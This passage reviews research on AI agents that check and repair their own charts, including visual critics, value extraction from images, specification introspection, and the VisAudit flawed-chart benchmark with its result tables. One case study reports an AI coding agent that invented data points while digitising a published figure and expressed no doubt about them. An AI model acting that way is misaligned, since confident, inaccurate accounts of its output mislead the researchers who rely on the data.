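The gain for Gemini looks solid. It was 8.8 points on the 70 tasks that Yang had not used to develop the prompts, and 8.4 points when another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged a sample of 30 of those tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, the intervals include zero, and the structured critic gave a worse chart than the free-form one almost as often as a better one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the sample of 30, GPT-5.4-mini gained 3.0 points and Claude lost 0.9.

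The experiment compares two critics with each other, so the gains don't measure how much either one improves on using no critic. Gemini also had the most room to improve, since it scored seven to nine points below the other models with the free-form critic. The structured critic roughly closed that gap.

The scores are even less informative about numerical accuracy, because the rubric mixes it with design. The rubric covers task compliance, structure, visual encoding and readability, so moving a legend off the data can raise a chart's score, as can correcting a bar from 74 to 47. The results don't include how many wrong values the critics found or missed, so the 8.41 points can't be converted into a detection rate.

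Individual cases are better evidence. In one, GPT-5.4-mini drew a stacked bar chart in the right form, but its values didn't match the supplied table. The structured critic described the mismatch clearly enough for the code-writing model to act on it, and the chart scored 39 points higher than with the free-form critic. In another, a radial chart had categories on the wrong rings, and the structured critic's diagnosis added 49 points. This was also a numerical error, because it attached values to the wrong categories. The score for these cases averages the rubric score with resemblance to the reference figure. A visual critic can evidently help to correct wrong numbers in a finished figure, at least when it has something to compare them with.

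### Damage to charts that were already good

Yang also grouped the tasks by how closely the free-form critic's final chart resembled the reference figure. The table gives the structured critic's average gain on the rubric in each group, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Resemblance score | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | +12.45 (20) | +11.05 (4) | +8.88 (5) |
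| 20–40 | +16.65 (26) | +8.52 (17) | +3.12 (24) |
| 40–60 | +3.90 (13) | −3.17 (20) | −1.23 (16) |
| Over 60 | +2.66 (41) | −0.13 (59) | −0.68 (55) |

The structured critic appears to help poor charts a lot and to slightly harm good ones, except with Gemini. Some of this pattern is probably a selection effect, because charts that came out badly or very well in one run will tend to come out closer to average in the next, even if the critic stays the same. Yang did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, which would have helped show how large this effect is.

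The cases that Yang examined by hand are more direct evidence of over-editing. Of 30 cases selected for diagnosis, 17 had got worse, 13 of them mainly because of the intervention or the repair. The critic had often described the figure reasonably well but then recommended unnecessary changes, or the code-writing model made the changes badly. In three other cases, the critic accepted a plausible chart that was wrong. The last case combined an ambiguous request with a harmful repair. Because Yang selected the cases, 13 out of 17 is not an estimate of how often over-editing is to blame in general.

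One set of histograms was already close to correct, but further criticism led to changes that lowered its score by 27 points. In another case, a small complaint about the styling of a sunburst chart, which shows nested categories as rings, led to a failed repair that lowered the score by 76 points. Edits like these can also introduce wrong numbers, because styling code is often next to the code that prepares the data. Yang warns that a repair prompted by a minor remark can change the data distribution.

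The free-form prompt encourages over-editing. It tells the critic to write detailed instructions for enhancing the plot and to suggest improvements in clarity and aesthetics, but never mentions the option of leaving the plot alone. The structured prompt tells the critic to preserve what is correct, but still requires a section of revision instructions.

An obvious remedy is to let the critic decide whether a chart needs revision. Yang tried this with GPT-5.4-mini on the same 30 cases.

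| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten good charts that the critic had made worse | 76.34 | 79.08 |
| Ten poor charts that the critic had improved | 74.80 | 63.38 |
| All 30 charts | 63.72 | 62.19 |

The gate protected some good charts but prevented much of the improvement in poor ones. It blocked two needed repairs, and in three other cases it led to repairs that were too small. The averages imply that the remaining ten charts gained about four points. An instruction to keep edits small lowered the overall average to 60.69.

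The gate failed because it relied on how good the chart looked, and a chart with badly wrong data can look good. Leaving a good chart alone also saved only a few points on average, while leaving a seriously wrong one alone could forfeit a gain of 40 points or more. In terms of the earlier rule for revision, the gate made the agent spoil a smaller share of right charts but also correct a smaller share of wrong ones.

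The size of the gate's effect is uncertain, however, because Yang chose the two groups by their earlier results. Even without a gate, charts picked because they improved will tend to do worse in a new run, and charts picked because they deteriorated will tend to do better. The five blocked or undersized repairs are stronger evidence than the averages. A larger test of over-editing would need many charts known to be correct, which VisAudit provides.

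### A reviewer that rarely edits

Reviewers can also do too little. *Agentic Authoring of Interactive Multiview Visualizations in Genomics* (van den Brandt, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of producing charts in Gosling, a language for genomics charts with several linked views. Two methods, a single attempt and a fixed sequence of three steps, had no visual feedback. The other four used agents that looked at a new screenshot after every edit. Either one agent did all the work or three specialists shared it, in each case with and without a final reviewer. All six methods used GPT-5.4 and ran three times on each of 159 requests, for a total of 2,862 runs.

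The reviewer could look up fields and values in the data, edit the chart and consult a collection of design guidelines. Yet adding the reviewer had no significant effect on quality, which an AI judge rated on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, each step by the single agent, or by the specialists for data and visual encoding, raised the rating by about 0.12, while each step by the reviewer raised it by almost nothing.

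Adding a reviewer lowered the chart's similarity to the reference by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the cost of a run from $3.28 to $3.49 with one agent and from $3.65 to $4.98 with three.

Van den Brandt and colleagues note that the reviewer rarely chose to edit, although it could. This is likely partly because it came last, after agents running on the same model had already looked at the screenshots and confirmed the chart, so few faults visible to that model may have remained. The instructions may also help explain why this reviewer did too little and MatPlotAgent's critic did too much, since the reviewer could simply confirm the chart, whereas the critic had to propose changes.

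Visual feedback seems to have helped. The agent-based methods scored about 0.2 points higher than a single attempt, with a somewhat larger advantage on complex charts. But having the same model look at the image again brought no measurable benefit.

The study is weak evidence about numerical errors in particular. Only one of the eight rated qualities was about using the right data, and nobody compared the AI judge's ratings with those of human experts. A reviewer that occasionally caught a wrong value might not have changed the average noticeably. In one published run, the data specialist corrected a transformation that earlier rounds had misapplied, while the reviewer added a track to help readers navigate the chromosome.

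### Critics that know what to expect

A visual critic has a better chance of finding wrong numbers if it knows roughly what the figure should look like. Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*, added such a critic to cmbagent, a system of agents that carries out scientific analyses by itself. Whenever cmbagent draws a new plot, GPT-4o lists the features the plot should have if the analysis is right. A vision-language model called the Plot Judge compares the image with this list without seeing the code. If it finds problems, a second agent, the Plot Debugger, uses them and the code to suggest fixes. The coding agents then redraw the plot, and the Plot Judge checks the new version.

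One task was to plot the strength of temperature variations in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The horizontal axis shows the multipole ℓ, which is larger for variations over smaller angles. According to GPT-4o's list, the curve should have its first peak near ℓ = 220, at about 5,600 square microkelvin. In the agent's plot, the first peak was near ℓ = 900 and orders of magnitude too high.

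The Plot Debugger traced the problem to a single line that multiplied the spectrum by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, which the library function had already done. This factor is about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and grows with ℓ, so the second multiplication moved the peak to the right as well as upwards. Once the agents removed it, the new plot matched the theory.

The critic found this silent numerical error without a table of correct values because physics predicts what the curve should look like. No theory predicts how many tonnes South produced in 2025. Even in physics, the method probably works best for large errors, since a peak that is 2% too high would be hard to notice on a plot. The critic's expectations also come from a language model's knowledge, so it might treat a real but surprising result as a mistake.

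cmbagent has a separate discovery mode for surprising results, in which an agent called the Plot Scientist treats deviations from theory as leads to investigate. The system's benchmark scores come from this mode. In each of ten tasks, Gandhi and colleagues gave the system data and a standard model that did not fit the data, and the system had to find a better model.

| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 10 |
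|---|---|
| Coding agents alone | 2–3 |
| Planning agents added, but no judge | 4–5 |
| Full workflow, with a judge that reads statistics as text | 5 |
| Full workflow, with a judge that looks at the plots | 7–8 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the judge can see the plots. Seeing them let the system solve two more tasks with GPT-4o as the judge and three more with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without failing any it had solved from text alone. Gandhi and colleagues report that the text-only systems often missed subtle features such as a second peak or a regular pattern in the residuals.

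The benchmark has only ten tasks, and the standard model was wrong in all of them, so it can't measure false alarms. A system that always rejected the standard model would not be penalised. Recognising that a theory doesn't fit the data is also a different skill from recognising one's own coding error. The main evidence for the Plot Judge and Plot Debugger is the corrected spectrum.

### Trained critics

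Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to criticise charts in *VIS-Shepherd*. They started with 1,700 good charts made by people and had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet draw charts from the same data for the same purpose. Annotators with expertise in visualisation compared the results with the human originals and wrote critiques. Pan and colleagues trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,500 of these critiques, and its feedback was comparable in quality to that of models ten times larger.

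The training data includes charts without serious defects, where the critic should say so and perhaps suggest an optional improvement. The scoring rubric also penalises critics for reporting defects that don't exist. Both should discourage over-editing. But the rubric measures how well a critique agrees with a human one, and a critique that concerns only layout can still score well. In the published example, the defects are a legend that overlaps the chart, marks that run past the end of an axis, and labels that are hard to match to the marks. A high score therefore doesn't show that the critic detects wrong values or that its advice leads to a correct chart.

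Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Test-Time Refinement for Plot-to-Code Generation via Visual-Code Diagnostics*, trained a critic with only 2 billion parameters for the narrower task of writing code that reproduces a given chart image. The critic receives the target image, the current code and the image that code produces. It identifies the type of error and inserts comments next to the suspicious lines. The code-writing model then rewrites only those parts, which limits over-editing.

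Guo and colleagues created training examples by having GPT-4o make three faulty versions of each of 1,000 correct scripts. One version had a data error, one had a style error in a single element, and one had an error in the overall style. The critic learned to compare the versions in every ordered pair, including those with the original, so each script yielded 12 examples.

On ChartMimic, a benchmark for reproducing charts, the trained critic did better than much larger untrained critics. The table gives the average score for text, layout, chart type and colour with two code-writing models.

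| | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 66.2 | 81.6 |
| Self-debugging | 67.6 | 83.4 |
| Several cooperating agents | 70.3 | 86.5 |
| Untrained critic, 32 billion parameters | 70.9 | 85.1 |
| Trained critic, 2 billion parameters | 73.4 | 87.6 |

None of the four components of this score compares the plotted values. The critic has a category for data errors, but it could miss all of them and still raise the average by fixing titles and colours. GPT-4o's overall rating also rose, from 64.4 to 71.8 with Qwen3-VL-8B, but it doesn't separate data from appearance.

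Guo and colleagues' critic also depends on a correct image of the chart, which a user who asks for a new chart doesn't have. The user usually has the source table instead. To use the table as a reference, a visual critic would have to read the plotted values off the image accurately enough to notice when one differs.

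## Reading values back out of a finished chart

The most direct way to check the numbers in a chart is to have a vision-language model read them from the image and compare them with the source table.

*PlotGen*, by Goswami, Rossi and colleagues (2025), describes a plotting agent that includes this check. It works in four steps.

1. A planning agent breaks the request into programming steps and describes the data file.
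2. A code-writing model writes the script and repairs crashes, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. A numeric feedback agent, which runs on GPT-4V, recovers the data from the draft figure. It compares them with the original table to see whether the script plotted all the rows and columns properly, and judges whether the chart type suits the request. If it finds a mismatch, it describes the problem to the code-writing model.
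4. Two more agents check the text in the figure and its visual design. All three feedback agents repeat their checks until the result is satisfactory or they run out of attempts.

The numeric comparison is loose, because Goswami and colleagues expect the recovered data to show similar trends to the original data, even if the values are not exactly the same. In the example of the two plants, South's output rises from 35 to 47 and stays below North's. In the faulty chart, it still rises, but to 74, so the trends differ only in that South overtakes North. If the bar reached 51 instead, South would rise and stay below North's 52, and the trends would match even though the value would be four thousand tonnes too high.

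PlotGen scored higher than MatPlotAgent on MatPlotBench with all four code-writing models.

| | WizardCoder-33B | Magicoder-6.7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 36.9 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 48.9 |
| MatPlotAgent | 46.0 | 51.7 | 47.5 | 61.2 |
| PlotGen | 48.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 65.7 |

It is unclear how much the numeric agent contributed to these gains of 3 to 6 points. Removing the visual agent lowered performance by 10–15% and removing the text agent lowered it by 5–7%, but Goswami and colleagues give no figure for removing the numeric agent. The scores also come from the same kind of AI judge as MatPlotAgent's, and such a judge can miss a single wrong bar.

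### The limit set by pixels

The resolution of the image limits how small an error this check can find. If an axis runs from 0 to 100 and is 400 pixels high, each pixel represents 100/400 = 0.25 units. Changing a value from 52.8 to 52.9 raises the bar by 0.4 pixels, from 211.2 to 211.6. Some plotting software would show this as a slightly darker top edge. If the software rounds to whole pixels, the bar grows from 211 to 212 pixels. But every value from about 52.9 to 53.1 also gives 212, so an agent can't tell from the image which of them is right.

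Most serious errors are far above this limit. If the axis for the two plants runs from 0 to 80 over the same 400 pixels, the bar that reaches 74 instead of 47 is 135 pixels too high. But many systems shrink images before passing them to a model, and halving the height doubles the units each pixel represents.

A model can notice a missing legend without measuring anything, whatever the size of the image. A wrong value printed as a label is also easier to find than a wrong bar height, because the model can read the label as text, and "52.9" differs from "52.8" by a whole character. But if the script takes the label and the bar height from different columns, a model that reads only the label can approve a bar of the wrong height.

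### How accurately models read values

In practice, models make reading errors much larger than a pixel. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, tested structure and values separately with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model produced a table with the right rows, columns and headers for 194 of 200 charts (97%). They also asked it to fill in all the values for another 50 charts, once with data labels on the chart and once without. The average error was 1.3% with labels and 7.2% without. For a bar at 52.8, a 7.2% error is 3.8 units, or about 15 pixels on the axis above.

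This supports the common claim that numbers are harder to check than structure, although the share of correct tables and the average percentage error are on different scales. He and colleagues add that users can easily spot errors in a table's structure but find wrong values much harder to spot.

Newer models read charts better. In *PlotPick*, Carstensen (2026) tested nine models from 2025 and 2026 on 300 charts of six common types. The models scored between 79.1% and 96.0% on a measure that combines the share of true values recovered with the share of extracted values that were right. But the test counts a value as right if it is within 5% of the true one, so any reading from 19.0 to 21.0 is accepted for a true value of 20.0. It also ignores which series a value belongs to, so a model that swapped the values for North and South would get the same score.

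Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, show how much the tolerance matters. They had models extract every point from 200 synthetic scatter plots and counted an extracted point as correct if it lay within the tolerance of a real one. The table gives the percentage of extracted points that were correct at tolerances of 1%, 2% and 5% of the axis range.

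| | Within 1% | Within 2% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6 | 83.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.4 | 63.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 55.0 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7 | 36.2 | 75.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna almost always read values to within 5%, but it was off by more than 1% nearly half the time. These charts are dense, with 50 to 600 points, so a chart with four bars should be easier.

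A checker has to tolerate some reading error, and that tolerance determines which wrong values it can find. Suppose a model reads values on a 0–100 axis with normally distributed random errors and a standard deviation of 2 units, roughly between GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma in the table. The checker flags any value that differs from the source by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 4 units, it wrongly flags about 5% of correct values, and therefore about 60% of correct charts with 20 values each. To flag only 5% of those charts, it needs a tolerance of about 6 units. It then catches only half of 6-unit errors, and it catches 90% of errors only when they are about 8.6 units. An exact comparison would reject nearly every chart, which helps explain why PlotGen compares trends.

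Repeated readings can reduce random error. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Maimuna S. (2026) had the same model extract a table several times and took the median of each cell. This improved accuracy by up to 23% in relative terms on complex charts of World Bank data. The median can't remove an error that recurs in most of the readings, such as measuring a bar against the wrong gridline.

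Asking a model to check its own readings seems to help less. Goel and colleagues showed four models the same images again with the points they had extracted, and told them to keep or remove each point. The share of correct points rose by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 3 for Qwen3.8 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma removed correct and incorrect points at nearly the same rate, so the points they kept were hardly more likely to be correct than before. For GPT-5.6 Luna, doing a separate second extraction and keeping only the points found both times worked better. This raised the share of correct points by 5.8 percentage points, though it also discarded many correct points and was tested on real charts rather than synthetic ones.

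The wording of the request can also cause errors. Sixty of the synthetic charts had a region with no data. GPT-5.6 Luna placed nine points in these regions when the prompt asked for every visible marker, but 651 when the prompt also stated a minimum number of points. A checker that gives the model the source table's row count could therefore lead it to invent rows it can't find in the chart. A program that checked only the length and format of the result would accept them.

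Reading charts back has nevertheless found real errors. While preparing his benchmark, Carstensen reviewed charts where several models' readings differed from the supposedly correct data, and confirmed by eye that eight of them had errors. The causes included data columns missing from the chart and typos in the plotting scripts. These differences were a useful reason to look closer, though they didn't show whether the image or the table was wrong.

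### False alarms and unwarranted confidence

Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, tested three models on 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 kinds of chart. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 79.9% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%, and the models usually did better than the general public. Claude's score is probably too low, because Claude often explained its answers at length and the grading script marked some correct ones as wrong.

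All three models scored at or near 100% when retrieving a value from a line or bar chart. On the scatter plot, GPT-5.2 got the value right 33% of the time and Gemini 7%, compared with 85% for the public and 25% for random guessing. Even the perfect scores don't show that a model can read values precisely, since it only has to pick the closest option.

In another experiment, Seto and colleagues gave the models a list of ways charts can mislead, such as an inappropriate scale or cherry-picked data, and asked which applied to each chart. The models could return an empty list if they found no fault. The test had 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, for 9,420 trials across the three models.

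| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong faults reported in corrected charts | 250 | 418 | 625 |
| Average per corrected chart | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Wrong faults reported in misleading charts | 2,291 | 4,364 | 5,191 |
| Average per misleading chart | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The models reported about as many false faults per chart in sound charts as in faulty ones. These averages are not false-alarm rates, because a model could report several faults in one chart. The most common false complaint was that the chart was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion. The models also had no source table to compare the charts with, so the experiment is better evidence about general visual criticism than about checking values.

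Models can also fail to mention that they can't see a chart properly. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) asked three models to find the false statement about each of 100 charts, then repeated the test with degraded images. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original charts | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Severe defocus blur | 54 | 51 | 50 |
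| Severe random (Gaussian) noise | 59 | 68 | 67 |
| Important parts covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |

The models flagged poor quality or asked for clarification in 9 to 20 of 100 cases with the blurred charts. They never did so with the noisy charts, although their accuracy fell by 8 to 21 points. They also often failed to acknowledge that part of a chart was covered. These results matter more when an agent works from a scan or a figure in an old paper, since its own charts are usually sharp.

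Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe such a failure from materials science in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. They were testing TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. For one test, they needed published measurements of how tungsten with a thin oxide layer releases deuterium, another form of hydrogen. They asked a Codex agent running on GPT-5.4 to digitise the figure containing them.

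The agent captured some complex trends but ignored or invented other data points, and it expressed no doubt about its accuracy. The researchers eventually had to digitise the figure by hand. Bhave and colleagues don't say how many points were wrong, so the case gives no error rate. The researchers judged the simulation against the digitised points, so invented points could have led them to adjust a good model to fit data that nobody had measured.

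The agent had no source table to check its points against. It could have plotted them over the original figure, which would have exposed any that didn't lie on the published curves. People who digitise charts already do this. One practitioner interviewed by He and colleagues trusts interactive tools because they show exactly where each extracted point lies on the chart.

### Reading the specification instead of the pixels

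An agent that drew the chart itself can avoid most of these reading errors. Libraries such as Plotly and Vega-Lite draw a chart from a specification, a structured file that contains the plotted values, labels and colours. For the two plants, the specification gives South's value for 2025 as 74, and a short program can compare this with the 47 in the table. The program can also detect a difference as small as that between 52.8 and 52.9, and it needs no allowance for reading errors.

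In *Beyond Pixels*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe Introspective and Interactive Visual Grounding, a system that gives agents tools for reading chart specifications. One tool returns a chart's full specification, a step they call introspection. Others let the agent zoom in, hide a series or select a region. To check whether two lines cross, for example, an agent can zoom in where they come close and then look up the exact coordinates there.

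Lu and colleagues tested the tools on iPlotBench, which has 500 interactive figures and 6,706 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one bar is lower than another. The agent sees only an image of each figure, recreates the chart in Plotly, and then answers the questions. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. The data score measures how closely the recreated values match the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

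| Tools | Data score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 77.8% |
| Interaction only | 0.894 | 78.5% |
| Introspection only | 0.902 | 80.2% |
| Both | 0.891 | 80.6% |

The gains are small for a method that returns exact values, probably mainly because the agent could read only the specification of its own recreation of the chart. If the agent misread a bar of 47 as 49 while recreating it, the specification would return 49. Some questions also need more than a list of values. On questions about the shapes of lines and whether they cross, introspection alone raised accuracy on well-recreated charts only from 73.8% to 75.7%, while both kinds of tool together raised it to 80.5%. The benchmark therefore probably understates how useful a specification is to an agent that has the source table and only needs to compare values.

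The tools also made some models worse. The smallest Qwen model's data score fell from 0.852 to 0.642, and its accuracy from 94.8% to 87.0%. The two largest Qwen models improved slightly on both measures. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of managing the tools while working on the task. A fixed script that extracts the values and compares them with the table would avoid this problem, because the model wouldn't have to choose tools.

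A correct specification doesn't guarantee a correct image. If the vertical axis ends at 50, North's bar for 2025 stops at the edge of the chart, even though its value in the specification is 52. An agent should therefore look at the image as well.

The specification shows which values the script plotted, but not whether they were right. If the script reads 74 from the wrong column, both its data and the specification contain 74, and a comparison between them will pass. To catch the error, the agent has to find the right cell in the source file independently of the script. A derived value may have no such cell, in which case the specification confirms only that the chart shows what the script computed.

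## VisAudit: finding and repairing planted flaws in charts

An agent that checks its own chart can usually open the plotting script and the source table as well as the image. VisAudit, the October 2026 benchmark in which Liu and colleagues plant flaws in charts, gives agents all three. The flaws affect titles and legends as well as plotted values, so the benchmark also tests the claim that numbers are harder to check than structure.

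The charts come from *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1.5 million. AI models wrote the plotting code for each chart, extracted a data table from it and described it in a text summary. Liu and colleagues planted flaws in the code of 854 of these charts but left the data tables and summaries unchanged. The table shows their ten kinds of flaw applied to the chart of the two plants.

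| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong title | The title says "Electricity use by plant" |
| Wrong axis label | The vertical axis says "Number of employees" |
| Missing legend | Nothing explains the two colours |
| Swapped legend labels | The legend gives North's colour to South and South's to North |
| Altered value | South's bar for 2025 reaches 75 instead of 47 |
| Swapped series | The legend is right, but each plant's bars show the other's output |
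| Dropped series | South's bars are missing |
| Wrong chart type | The chart has lines instead of bars |
| Axis truncation | The axis ends at 50 and cuts off North's 52 |
| Wrong colour | South is red, but the summary says it is blue |

A fixed program truncated the axes, and a Mistral model planted the other nine kinds of flaw by editing the code. To alter a value, the model multiplied one number by 0.45, 1.6 or 2.25, so South's 47 would become 21, 75 or 106. Its instructions were to shift the value by at least about 10% of the plotted range. These errors are far above the limit set by pixels.

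A panel of AI judges then rejected any flaw that an agent couldn't notice from the table and summary. Of 10,945 candidates with a single flaw, 8,446 passed all the checks, and the researchers agreed with the panel on over 96% of a sample of 150. Rejecting such flaws makes the test fair, but it leaves out less visible errors, such as a misread business question.

The final set has 400 charts with one flaw, 900 with two and 600 with three. Agents review them in three tracks:

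- **Flaw described.** The instruction names the kind of flaw. For an altered value, it says that one plotted value doesn't match the table, but not which one.
- **Flaw hidden.** The instruction says only that something in the chart contradicts the table or the summary.
- **Chart possibly correct.** Liu and colleagues add 300 correct charts. The instruction says that the chart may be fine, in which case the agent should leave the script alone.

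### Recovery and preservation

A program grades each repair by extracting properties such as titles, axis labels, legend entries and plotted values from the original chart, the flawed chart and the agent's final chart. It then computes two scores:

recovery = restored properties / properties that the flaw changed

preservation = unaffected properties that still match / (unaffected properties + properties that the agent added)

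Numbers must match to about one part in a billion, and text must match except for capitalization and spacing. The looser rule for truncated axes accepts any limits that cover the required range. Full recovery and full preservation count only scores of 100%.

Suppose the program extracts eight properties from the chart of the two plants: the title, the vertical axis label, two legend entries and four values. Someone changes South's value from 47 to 75 and removes the legend, which changes three properties and leaves five unaffected. An agent then restores both legend entries, misses the wrong value and adds the label "Year" to the horizontal axis, which had none before.

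Its recovery is 2/3, or 67%, and its preservation is 5/(5 + 1), or 83%. The incomplete recovery matters because South still appears to overtake North, but the incomplete preservation is harmless and arguably an improvement.

Exact matching can also give a good repair a low score. If another agent corrects the 75 but names the legend entries "North plant" and "South plant", its recovery is only 1/3, even though the chart has no errors.

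Neither score measures whether the agent noticed the flaw. An agent may find a flaw but fail to fix it, so full recovery combines the detection rate with the repair rate.

### Described and hidden flaws

The table gives the percentage of the 1,900 flawed charts on which each model achieved full recovery and full preservation.

| | Recovery, flaw described | Recovery, flaw hidden | Preservation, flaw described | Preservation, flaw hidden |
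|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0 | 47.4 | 97.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1 | 45.6 | 91.4 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1 | 39.7 | 71.6 | 50.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 30.8 | 87.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.2 | 27.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1 | 25.1 | 55.9 | 37.8 |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the best current agents would probably do better. Differences between kinds of flaw may carry over to stronger models more reliably than the overall rates do.

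The description roughly doubled full recovery for Claude and Qwen, so they could evidently repair many flaws that they didn't find or recognise as flaws on their own. It also raised preservation for every model, presumably because an agent told what is wrong has less reason to change anything else.

Ranking the models by execution rate would have given a very different order. With the flaw hidden, Claude's programs produced a figure in 99.9% of cases and Gemini's in 90.4%, but Gemini repaired far more charts.

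The 47.4% also comes mainly from charts with several flaws. With the flaws hidden, Gemini fully repaired 60.5% of charts with one flaw, 46.8% with two and 39.7% with three. Averaged over the seven models, the full-repair rate fell from 55% to 34% and then 27%, while the graded recovery score stayed between 62% and 64%. So the agents usually restored a good part of a chart with several flaws, but often stopped before finishing. They decided when to stop, so in most of these cases they had in effect checked a chart that was still wrong and accepted it.

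Results are similar on another benchmark in which models are told what to change. *VisEditBench* (Rahman, Azimlu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,395 editing tasks, mostly about layout (57.5%) or labels and annotations (24.9%). The best of 20 models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, passed 74.5%. GPT-4o passed 55.8% in a single attempt and 68.0% as part of an agent that draws several versions, looks at them and refines the best one. When people graded the same GPT-4o outputs, the gain was smaller, from 51.7% to 59.1%.

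But VisEditBench is weak evidence about numerical accuracy. Its AI judge sees the instruction, the original or target chart and the new chart, but no source table, so it could easily miss a small change in one bar. VisAudit's exact comparison would detect the change, but it would also penalise harmless differences in wording.

### Correct charts and extra turns

The 300 correct charts show how often agents try to repair charts that have no flaws. The table's first column gives the percentage of these charts whose script the agent left unchanged, and the second gives the percentage with full preservation.

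| | Script left alone | Full preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.3 | 50.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 33.0 | 64.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32.7 | 59.7 |

If every edit to a correct chart counts as a false alarm, false-alarm rates range from 28% to 67%. Many of these edits did no measurable harm. Ministral, for example, edited 67% of the correct charts but changed a measured property in only 35%. Qwen edited the fewest correct charts, but an agent can achieve that by rarely editing anything, and Qwen fully repaired only 26.4% of the flawed charts in this track. Gemini is more impressive because it left 64.0% of the correct charts alone and fully repaired 48.2% of the flawed ones.

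Other studies have also found high false-alarm rates. Seto and colleagues found that models reported many nonexistent faults in sound charts, but those models had no source table. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) showed models images of real charts and asked which were misleading. GPT-4.1 caught 94% of the misleading charts, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged nearly 40% of the sound ones. Even with the source table, the summary and the script, most of VisAudit's agents edited more than a third of the correct charts.

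Such a reviewer can therefore do more harm than good if most charts are already correct. When the chart might be correct, Gemini fully repaired 62.0% of the charts with one flaw and changed a measured property in 20.7% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 3. By the earlier rule for revision, its review would increase the number of fully correct charts only if fewer than about 75% were correct initially. For Gemma, the limit is about 51%. These limits are rough because a changed property isn't always an error and a repaired chart may contain new changes.

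Telling agents that the chart might be fine didn't make them more careful with the flawed charts either. On the same 1,900 charts, six of the seven models had lower full preservation than in the track where they knew something was wrong. Gemma's fell the most, from 50.3% to 37.5%.

Giving agents more turns hardly helped. A turn is one tool call, such as reading a file, running the script or viewing the image. Liu and colleagues limited Gemma and Qwen to 3, 5 or 10 turns with the flaws hidden, and compared the results with unlimited runs.

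| Limit | Gemma, full recovery | Gemma, full preservation | Qwen, full recovery | Qwen, full preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 turns | 0.0 | 100.0 | 28.5 | 62.5 |
| 10 turns | 39.3 | 56.9 | 27.4 | 65.6 |
| No limit | 39.7 | 50.3 | 27.7 | 66.7 |

Agents given too few turns ran out before they could change anything, so preservation was perfect. Once Gemma had ten turns and Qwen had five, further turns added almost no repairs. Looking again at the same evidence seldom revealed flaws that the agents had missed. Liu and colleagues warn that extra turns can lead to unnecessary changes. Gemma did lose 6.6 points of preservation after the tenth turn, much as visual critics spoiled charts that were already good, but Qwen's preservation rose slightly.

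### Are numbers harder to check than legends?

VisAudit has 40 charts with a single flaw of each kind. The table gives the percentage of charts fully recovered, averaged over the seven models.

| Flaw | Described | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong title | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Wrong axis label | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Swapped series | 78.6 | 65.0 |
| Swapped legend labels | 69.6 | 55.7 |
| Axis truncation | 74.6 | 55.7 |
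| Dropped series | 77.9 | 54.6 |
| Altered value | 68.2 | 52.9 |
| Wrong colour | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| Missing legend | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Wrong chart type | 37.5 | 31.1 |

Numbers do not appear to be generally harder to check than structure. With the flaw hidden, the models repaired missing legends and wrong chart types least often, and both are typical structural errors. Each of the seven models repaired altered values more often than either of these. Swapped series and swapped legend labels, which also count as numerical errors, had higher repair rates than both structural errors too.

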